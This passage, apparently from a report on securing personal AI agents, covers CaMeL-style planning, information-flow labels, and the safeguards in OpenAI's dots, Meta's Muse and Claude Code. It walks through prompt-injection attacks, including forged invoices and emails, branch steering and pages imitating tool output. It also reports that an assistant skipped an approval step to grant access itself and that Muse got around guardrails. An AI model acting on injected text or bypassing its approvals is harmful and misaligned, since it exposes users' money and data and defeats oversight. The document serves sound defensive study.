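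CaMeL is harder to apply to computer use, because an agent that clicks through websites normally looks at the page before every move. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) has the privileged model write out in advance what to do in each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of it was fallbacks that a given run never used. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, and did better with stronger planning models.

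More branches also give an attacker more chances to redirect the program. Foerster and colleagues, two of whom helped develop CaMeL, found that someone who controls part of a web page can make the reading model give a false answer, which sends the program down the wrong branch. They call this branch steering. Policies help little here because a click has no fixed effect. A policy can check an email's recipient, but the same click might close a notice on one page and open a malicious site on another.

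Another approach lets the privileged model see a little of what the agent has read. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025), the quarantined model can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a predefined list, but no free text. A number cannot contain a command, so the privileged model can safely use it to choose its next step.

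The ban on free text is deliberate. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggested that a coding agent might accept short, strictly formatted names from outside documents, limited to perhaps 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a commentary on the paper, wondered whether an inventive attacker could fit a harmful suggestion into even a name that short.

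Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this restriction:

| Agent | What the planner receives | Tasks completed, without → with | Attacks that succeeded, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Type of bug, file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |

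The scheduling agent is the closest to Ana's. It turns the other person's emails into a list of proposed times and passes only that list to the planner. This restriction did not lower its success rate, because meeting times fit easily into a list. Bug reports are harder to reduce to line numbers, and the coding agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to settle on the list for bugs. A dishonest review can still earn a high score, but they treat such misinformation as a separate problem from prompt injection and do not claim to prevent it.

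*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that plan a whole task in advance with agents that plan one step at a time, using well-defined tasks that involve looking up and combining data. The two were about equally accurate, and planning in advance used far fewer tokens. However, the agents that planned in advance could revise a plan that had failed, which CaMeL's strict version doesn't allow. The researchers also thought step-by-step planning might still suit more exploratory work.

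### Policies that someone has to write

CaMeL can block a bad recipient only if someone has written a policy that distinguishes good recipients from bad ones. Its developers acknowledge that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved" and list the work of specifying and maintaining policies as a weakness. They also warn that users who face too many approval requests will tire of reading them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, since he still struggles with the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

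The company behind a consumer agent would have to supply those defaults. Requiring approval for new recipients suits nearly everyone, but default rules about who may read which document are harder to set because the sharing settings on most people's files are incomplete or out of date.

CaMeL also checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call. Suppose Ana asks her agent to cancel her hotel and book another. The policy could refuse the new booking because its price came from an untrusted page, after the agent has already cancelled the old one. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take, and a verifier checks each path against rules such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted content". A rule can also require approval before a certain action,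 or require the agent to finish something it has started.

If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The check treats loops as if they might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether an address is in Ana's contacts, can't be checked until the program runs.

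### Keeping track from one request to the next

CaMeL's guarantees cover a single request, but a personal agent carries information from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. If the agent loads Monday's notes into its context on Tuesday, the instruction reaches the planner and the account number reaches the payment tool.

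SPA stores each result in two parts. The planner receives only a description, such as "invoice details, from Monday's request". The content and its security label stay in a separate store until the plan runs. The planner gets one attempt at each request and no feedback if the plan fails the check, because Girrens and Wang want to prevent it from repeatedly adjusting an unsafe plan to make it pass. CaMeLoT allows such repairs. The risk seems modest there, since the feedback comes from a program that has not yet read anything, but a repaired plan could still satisfy the wording of a rule without serving its purpose.

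SPA also replaces CaMeL's separate policies with one general rule. Every value has a confidentiality level c, for how secret it is, and an integrity level i, for how far the system trusts its source. If the levels form a simple scale, a value that combines two others gets

(max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂)),

so it is as secret as the more secret one and as trustworthy as the less trusted one. A value may go into a tool only if c(value) ≤ c(tool) and i(value) ≥ i(tool). On Tuesday the amount might come from the user and the account number from the invoice. Together they have the invoice's low integrity, and the payment tool refuses them.

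The same rule applies to decisions. If the user says, "Pay the deposit if the landlord has accepted," the payment depends on the landlord's email, even if the user supplied the amount and the account. The payment step therefore takes on the email's low integrity, and SPA rejects the plan.

On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, the rule proved expensive:

| SPA's tests | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
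|---|---|---|
| Single requests, fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, with the flow rule | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Linked requests, fixed plan only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Linked requests, with the flow rule | 35.3% | 0.2% |

For single requests, the flow rule stopped four successful attacks out of 949, all in the banking tasks, and rejected about half of all plans. Many ordinary errands involve acting on something another person wrote, which the rule forbids. SPA also labels the plan before any tool runs, so everything the mail tool returns gets the same label, whoever sent the message. One untrusted argument is enough to block a call, so an email to a recipient Ana chose herself can fail because its text quotes somebody else. CaMeL's policies can treat the recipient and the text differently. Girrens and Wang suggest similar refinements, and a way to raise a value's integrity after an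 explicit check, such as the user confirming the account number.

The tests provide little evidence about whether stored content must be hidden from the planner. When Girrens and Wang let the planner see it, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. But they note that the benchmark's attacks were not designed to take effect only at a later request, so the danger in the invoice example remains largely untested.

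### False text shown to the user

Ana asks her agent what her landlord, Daniel, wants. The quarantined model reads a forged email and reports that Daniel has changed banks and needs the rent in a new account. CaMeL's policies on tool calls don't block this report, because the agent hasn't sent a message or made a payment.

SPA treats the user's screen as a destination with its own rule and blacks out any item that breaks the rule. This works well for keeping secrets off a shared display, but it is less help against false messages. If the rule requires trusted text, the agent can't show Ana a summary of any email from outside, and if it allows untrusted text, the forged message gets through. A more practical remedy is to use the tags to show the source next to the summary, so that Ana sees that the claim comes from an address Daniel has never used.

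The danger increases if Ana believes the summary and tells the agent to pay the new account. CaMeL, CaMeLoT and SPA all treat the user's request as trusted, so the account number is now tagged as trusted because it comes from Ana. The payment then passes a policy that would have stopped it if the agent had copied the number from the email. A check on all new payees, regardless of who supplied the number, would still catch it.

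## OpenAI's dots: background work with read-only tools

CaMeL's planner starts from a request the user has typed. OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, can also look for useful work when the user has asked for nothing, so there is no request to plan from. OpenAI handles this by letting a dot read but not change anything during this work.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user chooses to connect. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, the computer is an isolated cloud virtual machine. It can't access the user's laptop unless the user allows it. Dots reach connected apps through plugins, which numbered more than 4,000 at launch and more than 10,000 by December.

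### Proactive research

OpenAI calls a dot's unrequested work "proactive research." According to its help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes. The research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Neither the dot nor the user's settings can lift these limits. Checks the user has scheduled, such as a calendar review every morning, follow different rules.

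The limits exist because a change needs some authority from the user. When Ana asks her agent to answer Daniel, her request specifies the email's recipient and topic, and a gate can check the agent's action against it. When the agent works without a request, the gate has nothing to check against. Ana agreed to let the agent read her mail when she connected it, but she has not agreed to any particular message. Unrequested work should therefore end in a proposal, and her reply supplies the missing instruction.

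### The unbilled article

OpenAI illustrated this at launch with an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. As Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* tells it, the tester's dot noticed the omission, prepared an invoice and sent it once he approved. Under the rules for dots, the steps would be roughly these:

1. During proactive research, the dot reads the tester's connected apps. It finds that he delivered an article but finds no invoice for it, and saves a private note.
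2. It tells him what it found and shows him the invoice it would send. Nothing in his accounts has changed yet.
3. He approves. The dot now has an instruction and can use tools that write.
4. Before the email leaves, a separate check called auto-review compares the action with his instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements.
5. The dot sends the invoice.

The missing-invoice case suits the design well because the agent has to read widely to notice the gap, waiting a few hours for approval does almost no harm, and only the last step is hard to undo. Read-only work can also be useful to people who did not expect it to be, though the evidence here is one reporter's experience. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes herself as one of the biggest skeptics of such agents, but her dot's unrequested observations won her over soon after she set it up.

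Proactive research can also lead to an action instead of a proposal. Search Engine Journal reports that whatever a dot does with its findings follows the usual rules for actions, which users can relax. If the tester had already allowed his dot to send invoices on its own, it could apparently have found the unbilled article and sent the email without asking him. A safer default would require approval for any irreversible action that began in proactive research, even if the user normally allows that kind of action.

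### Allow, ask or block

Dots come with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask. Users can adjust them through Custom Rules, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* divides into three kinds:

| Rule | What the dot may do | How Ana might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Act without asking | Adding appointments to her own calendar |
| Ask | Prepare the action and wait for approval | Sending email |
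| Block | Nothing, even if it seems useful | Deleting mail |

The user always does some steps personally, such as changing a password. Asking Ana to approve the change would be a weak safeguard, because the agent would still handle her new password. A mistake could also lock her out of the account she would need to revoke the agent's access.

The protection a rule gives depends on what enforces it. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling a dot to draft emails but never send one until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients. This is good advice, but a rule that exists only as text in the dot's context has the same weakness as Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Auto-review adds a second check, but comparing an email with instructions in ordinary language takes judgement, so the reviewer is probably a language model too and can also make mistakes.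 The limit on proactive research is firmer because the research tools have no function for sending.

OpenAI probably enforces even this limit in its own software and not through the access token. Dots, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's agent for office tasks) and Codex (its coding agent) share the same plugin permissions. If Ana's connection lets her dot send an approved email, its token must permit sending. Google's server would enforce the research limit only if OpenAI kept a separate read-only token for research.

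Websites are harder to restrict. According to Engadget, dots can sign in with saved passwords without exposing them to the model. But an ordinary login has no scopes, so once a dot has signed in, it can press any button that Ana could. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, need the user's approval and a biometric check. Tom's Guide points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' own websites, and recommends one spending rule for both kinds of purchase.

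### Two meanings of read-only planning

A dot doing proactive research does read-only planning in the sense that it cannot write data. The term can also mean that the data an agent reads cannot steer its planner. CaMeL's privileged model fits this second meaning because it never sees the content of an email or file.

A planner with read-only tools can still propose a harmful step. Suppose Ana writes for a magazine, and a stranger posing as its accounts department emails her a new address for invoices. Her dot reads the email during proactive research. A week later, it finds an unbilled article and proposes sending the invoice to the new address. Ana sees that the article and fee are correct and approves the proposal. The stranger receives her bank details and the magazine never gets the invoice, even though the dot stayed within every limit on its research.

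In a similar example from holiday planning, OpenAI warns that text hidden in a listing or review could lead an AI to recommend the wrong listing. The attack doesn't require the model to have write access, because the user makes the booking.

Such proposals are hard to filter out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people. The false billing notice contains no suspicious command, and a careful bookkeeper might believe it too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks typed into the chat but failed more often against those that arrived through tools and outside content. Nearly everything a dot reads in proactive research arrives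 that way. Dots launched with the newer GPT-6 Astra, which may resist these attacks better.

A deception can persist in the dot's private notes. If the dot has saved the false address there, deleting the stranger's email will not remove the address from the notes. Disconnecting the mailbox stops new access but leaves the dot's memories in place. Ana can ask the dot not to use certain information, but Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported in December that users still could not delete individual memories. To clear what a dot has retained, they have to delete the dot.

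Designers could make proactive research harder to steer by restricting what it passes on. The model that reads the mail could be limited to filling in a form with the type of finding, the client, the article and the fee. Ordinary software would take the billing address from Ana's previous invoices and flag any new address along with the email it came from. This approach protected Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent. However, a form can hold only the kinds of finding its designer expected, and much of a proactive agent's appeal is that it finds things nobody thought to list.

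### How reading can do harm

Even with Gmail's read-only scope, an agent can see the login codes and password resets that other services send to the mailbox. An agent that sorts newsletters doesn't need them, and software between the mailbox and the model could withhold them. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), Google plans a more general control that will let users and administrators of Google Workspace, its suite of office services, keep chosen emails, files and folders from outside agents.

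Opening a web page can leak private text through the address, and other operations that look like reading send information out too:

| Operation | What leaves, and who receives it | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search the connected mailbox | The search words, to a mail provider that already holds the mail | Run |
| Open a web page | The full address, to the site's owner | Refuse addresses that the model composed or altered |
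| Load an image in an email | The fact that someone opened the email, often to its sender | Leave outside images unloaded |
| Search the web | The search words, to the search company | Remove names and private details |
| Look up a product through a shop's plugin | The query, to the shop | Send only details the user meant for that shop |

OpenAI acknowledges that web pages pose a danger. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes a Lockdown Mode that can limit or switch off browsing to reduce leaks, and OpenAI lists link checks among its protections. Proactive research cannot control a browser, so it avoids the most obvious route for leaks, but plugins can still leak data. If a dot has read Ana's health data and then searches a shop for products that suit her condition, the shop can infer the diagnosis from the query, even if the plugin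 classifies the search as read-only.

An agent can also reveal what it has read without being attacked. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads engineering on OpenAI's desktop app, gave his own agent access to his email, Slack, phone and other apps. Centrum.cz's *OpenAI pracuje na AI agentech, kteří za vás udělají vše* reports that, for the sake of testing, he accepts the risk that the model might use something from a private message in a document after failing to identify it as private. Asking him to approve the document before it goes out helps only if he recognises the private information and remembers where it came from.

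### Complaints and changes since launch

The same Czech article repeats a complaint about ChatGPT Work from before dots existed. A journalist tried to give the agent read-only access to cloud storage but found the setting complicated, and the system eventually required full access. Dots share plugin permissions with ChatGPT Work, so their users may have the same trouble. A Custom Rule that blocks changes to files would help, but it would not narrow the permission the storage service has granted.

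Evidence that dots at first asked for approval too often is indirect and comes from OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) says that in November Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at the company, reported more positive feedback on dots' proactivity "after many improvements". In December, when the company extended dots to subscribers of the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* said dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given.

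Fewer repeated requests should reduce approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them when there are many. But the dot now has to judge what an earlier approval covered. If Ana approved one invoice to the magazine, she may not have meant to approve the next. Tom's Guide advises users to state that approval of one message does not extend to later ones. To avoid this ambiguity, the software could record the recipient, the kind of action and an end date with each approval, and ask again about anything outside those terms.

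The December update also added a view of background work. Ortiz reports that users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's tasks from this view. Users who check it can more easily catch a bad plan early.

OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address, so that users can forward messages to the dot or copy it on a conversation. If strangers can also write to that address, they will have a second way to send text to the dot. Even if the dot accepts mail only from Ana, a message she forwards may contain a stranger's words, and the software should not treat those words as her instructions.

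From February 2027, Google will require AI agents to reach Workspace through its own servers for agents or its command-line tool. Help Net Security reports that both make the user confirm before an agent sends an email, changes who can see a file or makes bulk edits. A dot that connects this way would have to wait for confirmation before sending an email, even if its user had set a Custom Rule that lets it send email on its own.

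## Meta's Muse: a separate program that checks every outgoing action

Meta's personal agent, Muse, can send a request from its computer to the internet only if a program called Sentinel allows it. This check covers every service the agent contacts, whereas Google's confirmation step will cover only Google's own Workspace services.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users message it in its own app or on WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and buy things, even while the app is closed. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*, it connects to services including Google Workspace, Ticketmaster and Apple Health. It can also build its own connection to any service with a public API, an interface that lets other programs use the service.

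### One computer with two compartments

Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection but did not rely on that training. It designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack, according to Meta's technical account, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026).

Each user gets a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer in Meta's data centres that is separate from every other user's. Meta divides it into two compartments. The first, called the runtime cell, holds the agent's software, the user's files and the tools the agent runs. The agent can have administrator rights inside the cell, but those rights don't extend outside it. The second compartment holds the security services, including a set of models that inspect the text going into and out of the main model for signs of prompt injection.

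An attacker who takes over the agent through an email therefore controls the cell but not Sentinel. OpenClaw had no such division on Yue's Mac mini. Muse's protection depends on keeping the agent inside the cell, and Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases.

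### Credentials the model can use but not see

When Muse opens Ana's mailbox, its model never handles her access token. According to the newsletter article *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, a program outside the model's reach stores the real passwords and tokens, and the agent works with stand-ins. The real credential replaces the stand-in only at the network boundary, as the request leaves. Meta says this also protects passwords the user types into the agent's browser.

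Other companies use the same technique. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example in which a program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, sends a request to the code-hosting site GitHub without a key. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the key and forwards the request. The proxy adds this key only to requests for GitHub's address. Cloudflare argues that a program holding the key might leak it by accident or after an attacker has compromised the program.

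If a web page tricks Muse into trying to post Ana's Gmail token on a forum, Muse can post only a stand-in that is useless elsewhere. But a misled agent could still forward her mail without seeing the token, because the proxy attaches the real one to any request that Sentinel allows.

Hiding credentials from the model also doesn't protect them from an intruder who gets into the machine another way. On 2 November, Meta disclosed that a researcher had gained access to conversations and access tokens on test machines used by its own staff, about four months before launch. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that Meta fixed the flaw during early testing and paid the researcher $300,000. Meta has not disclosed how many machines the flaw exposed or what the tokens permitted.

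### One email from proposal to sending

Suppose Ana has connected her mailbox to Muse and asks it to tell Daniel that she will renew the lease. Meta's descriptions suggest roughly these steps:

1. The model reads Daniel's last email, writes a reply and produces a tool call to send it. The email is still only a proposal.
2. The call reaches Sentinel, which looks for an existing permission that covers it.
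3. Sentinel allows the email, blocks it or asks Ana. If she has already given Muse permission to send this kind of email, it goes out. If she has limited Muse to reading her mail, Sentinel should block it. If no permission settles the matter, she gets a request.
4. Ana approves the request.
5. The real access token replaces the stand-in, and Gmail sends the email.
6. The action appears in an audit trail, where Ana can see what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

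Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* also reports that Muse can suggest an action but Sentinel determines what happens to it. By default, Muse needs approval to send an email or make a purchase, but it can do some low-risk tasks without asking.

Sentinel's main job is to compare an action with a list of stored permissions. This is simpler than the job of OpenAI's auto-review, which has to interpret instructions in ordinary language. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, but the comparison doesn't require a language model. If ordinary software does it, the wording of an email can't override a rule.

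### Why the request bypasses the model

David Singleton, who leads engineering for consumer products at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, has said that approval requests go to the user without passing through the model. He gave prompt injection as the reason.

Suppose a hidden instruction has misled Muse into trying to send Ana's bank statement to a stranger. If Muse wrote the approval request, the request might read, "Send Daniel your answer about the lease?" Ana would say yes and unknowingly approve the email to the stranger. If Sentinel instead built the request from the tool call, Ana would see the stranger's address and the attachment. Her answer also has to bypass the model, as with the gated delete function.

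The model may try to get around an approval even when nobody is attacking it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes developers testing their workplace assistant, which was meant to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends that users confirm riskier actions with something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device) or a biometric check.

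The article also recommends that each approval work only once, which creates a small problem. If the connection drops just after Ana approves an email, Muse may have no confirmation that it was sent, and trying again could send it twice. In the article's design, an identical retry returns the original receipt instead of repeating the action.

Requiring a passkey would also help if someone else gained control of the user's Muse session. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could steal the token that Muse's app uses to control the agent. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day. A thief with that token can give Muse orders as if he were Ana, and he might also be able to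 approve his own requests unless approvals require more than that token.

A direct request is only as accurate as the information in the call. Sentinel can copy the recipient's address and the text of the email, but it can't confirm that the text is true. If Muse misreads the lease and writes to Daniel that it ends in May, Ana has to notice the error herself.

### Permission choices

Users choose which apps Muse can reach and whether it can only read or also write. For email, Meta offers a choice between letting Muse read messages and letting it send them too. Axios reports that users can also limit a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. These are ways Ana might use such limits, and what each would still allow:

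| Limit | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Muse may read her mail | Seeing private messages and login codes |
| One service | Muse may send from Gmail but not WhatsApp | Email to anyone |
| One task | Muse may write to letting agents about a flat | Anything the software counts as part of the task |
| One transaction | Muse may send this email to Daniel | Nothing after that email |
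| A period of time | Muse may send email until Friday | Any number of emails before then |

The limits work best together. Permission to answer Daniel about the lease until Friday is much safer than permission to send email until Friday. The transaction limit is the easiest to enforce, because Sentinel can compare the call with the exact email Ana approved. A task limit is harder to enforce, because someone has to define which emails belong to the task.

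Muse also has a filter that removes login codes from email. According to eWEEK, a researcher got codes past the filter, and Meta paid $90,000 for the report and says it has fixed the weakness.

Like the rules for dots, a limit in Sentinel does not necessarily restrict the underlying token. If a permission to send email ends on Friday, Sentinel can start refusing the agent's requests then, but a thief who has copied the token could keep using it.

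### What Sentinel can and cannot judge

Sentinel can check where a request is going, what kind of action it is and whether a permission covers it, but not whether an allowed message is wise. Ana might let Muse negotiate the rent with Daniel, and Muse might mention that she has already turned down another flat. Ana approved both the recipient and the subject, but she would lose most of her bargaining power.

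Connectors that Muse writes for itself raise another difficulty, because nobody has worked out in advance which of their operations only read and which change something. Meta can do this for the built-in connectors because it worked with their providers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel asks the user when it finds no matching policy. That is a sensible default, but Ana has little basis for an answer if the request shows her only a web address and unfamiliar code.

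Sentinel may also consider what the agent has read. Vellum, an AI software company, describes a feature that marks any agent process that has taken in untrusted web content or other outside data. A marked process needs human approval to act on the outside world. This would enforce Meta's Agents Rule of Two in software.

If Vellum is right, the feature is a coarser version of CaMeL's tracking, because it marks a whole process rather than each value. An email assistant reads strangers' text almost as soon as it starts, so nearly everything it did afterwards would need approval unless an earlier permission took priority.

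Meta's disclosure in November shows that attacks on the model still get through. A malicious web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and persuaded the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta paid $90,000 for this finding, one of 64 valid reports from more than 630 submissions. Meta says its classifiers now catch the original attack and 100 variations. eWEEK points out that the disclosure includes no independent validation or false-alarm rate. The variations are also a fixed list, so catching them is weak evidence of protection against attackers who adapt.

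### Problems that employees found before launch

*Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle at launch, reported that some people inside Meta were concerned about how the agent handled its access to sensitive personal data. *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* summarises what Reuters heard from employees who had tested Muse as recently as launch week. One praised how it handled travel arrangements during a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others said that it had got around guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos, that it had repeatedly logged them out, and that its monitoring had turned itself off without explanation.

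Vishal Shah, a vice president at Superintelligence Labs, told Reuters that some mistakes were unavoidable but that protecting users had guided the design of the whole system. Sheasha also expects Muse to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones.

The report about the photos is the most worrying, although the summary does not explain how Muse reached them or who saw them. A consent screen is useful only if the software enforces the user's answer on every route to the data. If a user refuses access to a photo library but the agent can find the same photos through a signed-in browser, the refusal has little effect.

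### The seller who chose "allow always"

Matt Robb, who makes technology videos on YouTube, asked Muse to help him sell items on Facebook Marketplace. He later posted that the agent had given his home address to someone without permission, for a sale he had never agreed to. The posts went viral, and Singleton got involved.

Robb then explained that he had given permission without realising it. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Muse had written a template message with the pickup address. Robb expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address, but he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". Muse sent the message to everyone who made him an offer.

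Yue's rule failed because it existed only as text for the model. Robb's permission apparently worked as Meta intended, since he had given it and the messages matched it, but it was broader than he had in mind. He was looking at one message when he gave it, and the button also covered later messages to people who had not yet written to him.

The button was tempting because the alternative was also poor. "Allow one time" would have meant answering a request for every interested buyer, and Meta's executives themselves worry about approval fatigue. There is room for choices in between:

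| What Robb could approve | What happens when the next buyer makes an offer |
|---|---|
| This message to this buyer | Muse asks again |
| Replies about this item, without the address | Muse answers questions but asks before giving the address |
| The address for any buyer whose offer he accepts | Muse waits for him to accept an offer |
| This message to every buyer | Muse sends the address |

The third option is closest to what Robb seems to have expected, and it suits most private sales. Software can enforce it fairly well by searching outgoing messages for his exact address and checking whether he has accepted an offer, but it would miss a message that gave directions to his house without naming the street.

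Whichever options a designer offers, the screen should describe what a standing approval will do. "Muse will send your home address to everyone who makes an offer, without asking you again" is longer than "allow always", but Robb would have been much less likely to choose it. The software could also limit the number of recipients and end the approval when the item sells. These precautions matter most for information that the user can't take back.

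Robb's case is also relevant to the marking feature that Vellum describes. Muse presumably read the buyers' offers, which are untrusted content, before it sent those buyers his address without asking him. Either a standing approval overrides the mark, or Meta applies different rules to Marketplace, which it owns.

### The columnist whose text messages synced

Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., reported on 19 September that Muse could read all his text messages after he installed its Mac app, although he believed he had explicitly denied it access. He investigated and found that the app had copied the messages from his computer. Singleton replied that message syncing is opt-in, implying that Aten had turned it on, but Aten is certain he never did. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* confirms that Meta disputes his account.

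Nobody outside Meta can tell from these posts who is right, but Aten's broader complaint holds either way. Even if he did click something, he argued, "You should not design your system in a way that people end up surprised". Someone installing an app may pass through several screens in a minute, some from the operating system and some from the app, and can easily refuse access on one and grant it on another.

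Sentinel offers little protection here because, as SiliconANGLE describes it, it monitors what leaves the VM, and syncing brings data in. Once the messages are there, the model can read them without sending anything out for Sentinel to check. That leaves the consent screen as the main protection, and it has to cover a large amount of data at once, including private messages from people who never agreed to share them with Meta.

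A better design would ask for permission again before Muse first used the messages, when Ana could see why it needed them. It could start by requesting one conversation instead of the whole archive. The audit trail should also record each permission, with the date and the wording of the consent screen. Such a record could have settled the dispute between Aten and Singleton. Turning off syncing should delete the copies already in the VM as well as stop new ones.

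### Trust in Meta

Sentinel limits what Muse can do with a user's data, but Meta runs the machine that holds both. Meta's policy bars staff from looking inside a user's VM, though Singleton told Wired that the company could still technically do so, according to SiliconANGLE.

Sheasha says Muse sends limited data out of the VM in normal use, both to run the model (inference) and to report on how the system performs (telemetry). By default, Meta can use what people ask its models, though users can opt out of having their interactions used for training. Meta says it does not share conversations or VM data with its advertising systems, but it has acknowledged that some activity, such as shopping, could indirectly affect ads.

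Meta has promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. It would run in a trusted execution environment, hardware that protects data even from the company operating the computer. Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging service Signal, to design it. Meta has said it will publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* notes that the company set no dates for either.

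At launch, Meta promised the encrypted version for "later this year", and Axios reported that the company was aiming for the end of 2026. Meta has not confirmed its release, so for now users should assume that company policy, not encryption, keeps employees out of their data.

The published design will need to cover what happens to text sent to the model. If the model runs outside the VM, encrypting the VM alone would not stop Meta from reading the emails that Muse sends to the model. Muse also works while its user is asleep, so the protected hardware must be able to use the key without her. She would then be relying on the software inside that hardware, which Meta writes and updates, and the auditors would have to check each version.

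## Claude Code and a user study: how people answer permission requests

Muse and dots both leave their hardest decisions to the user, which protects users only if they read what they approve. Much of the published evidence on whether people read permission requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At launch, it could read files without asking but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that users approved roughly 93% of requests.

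Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. Anthropic contrasts this rate with how users respond to the plans Claude Code presents for approval, where they reject 39%. That suggests people read plans more closely, though they may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach.

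Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran without review, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

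Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up reviewing information about their agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust. An agent that infers its user's preferences from 50 quick approvals could therefore get them wrong.

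### How auto mode decides

Anthropic first cut the number of requests by 84% with a sandbox, in which Claude Code can write to the project folder but has no network access by default. In 2026 it added auto mode, which hands most of the remaining decisions to a classifier, a language model that labels each action as allowed or blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent requests kept people from leaving the agent alone with a long task, and that some developers had responded by bypassing the checks.

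Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside known rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because programmers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
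3. Everything else goes to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again and reasons through it before deciding.
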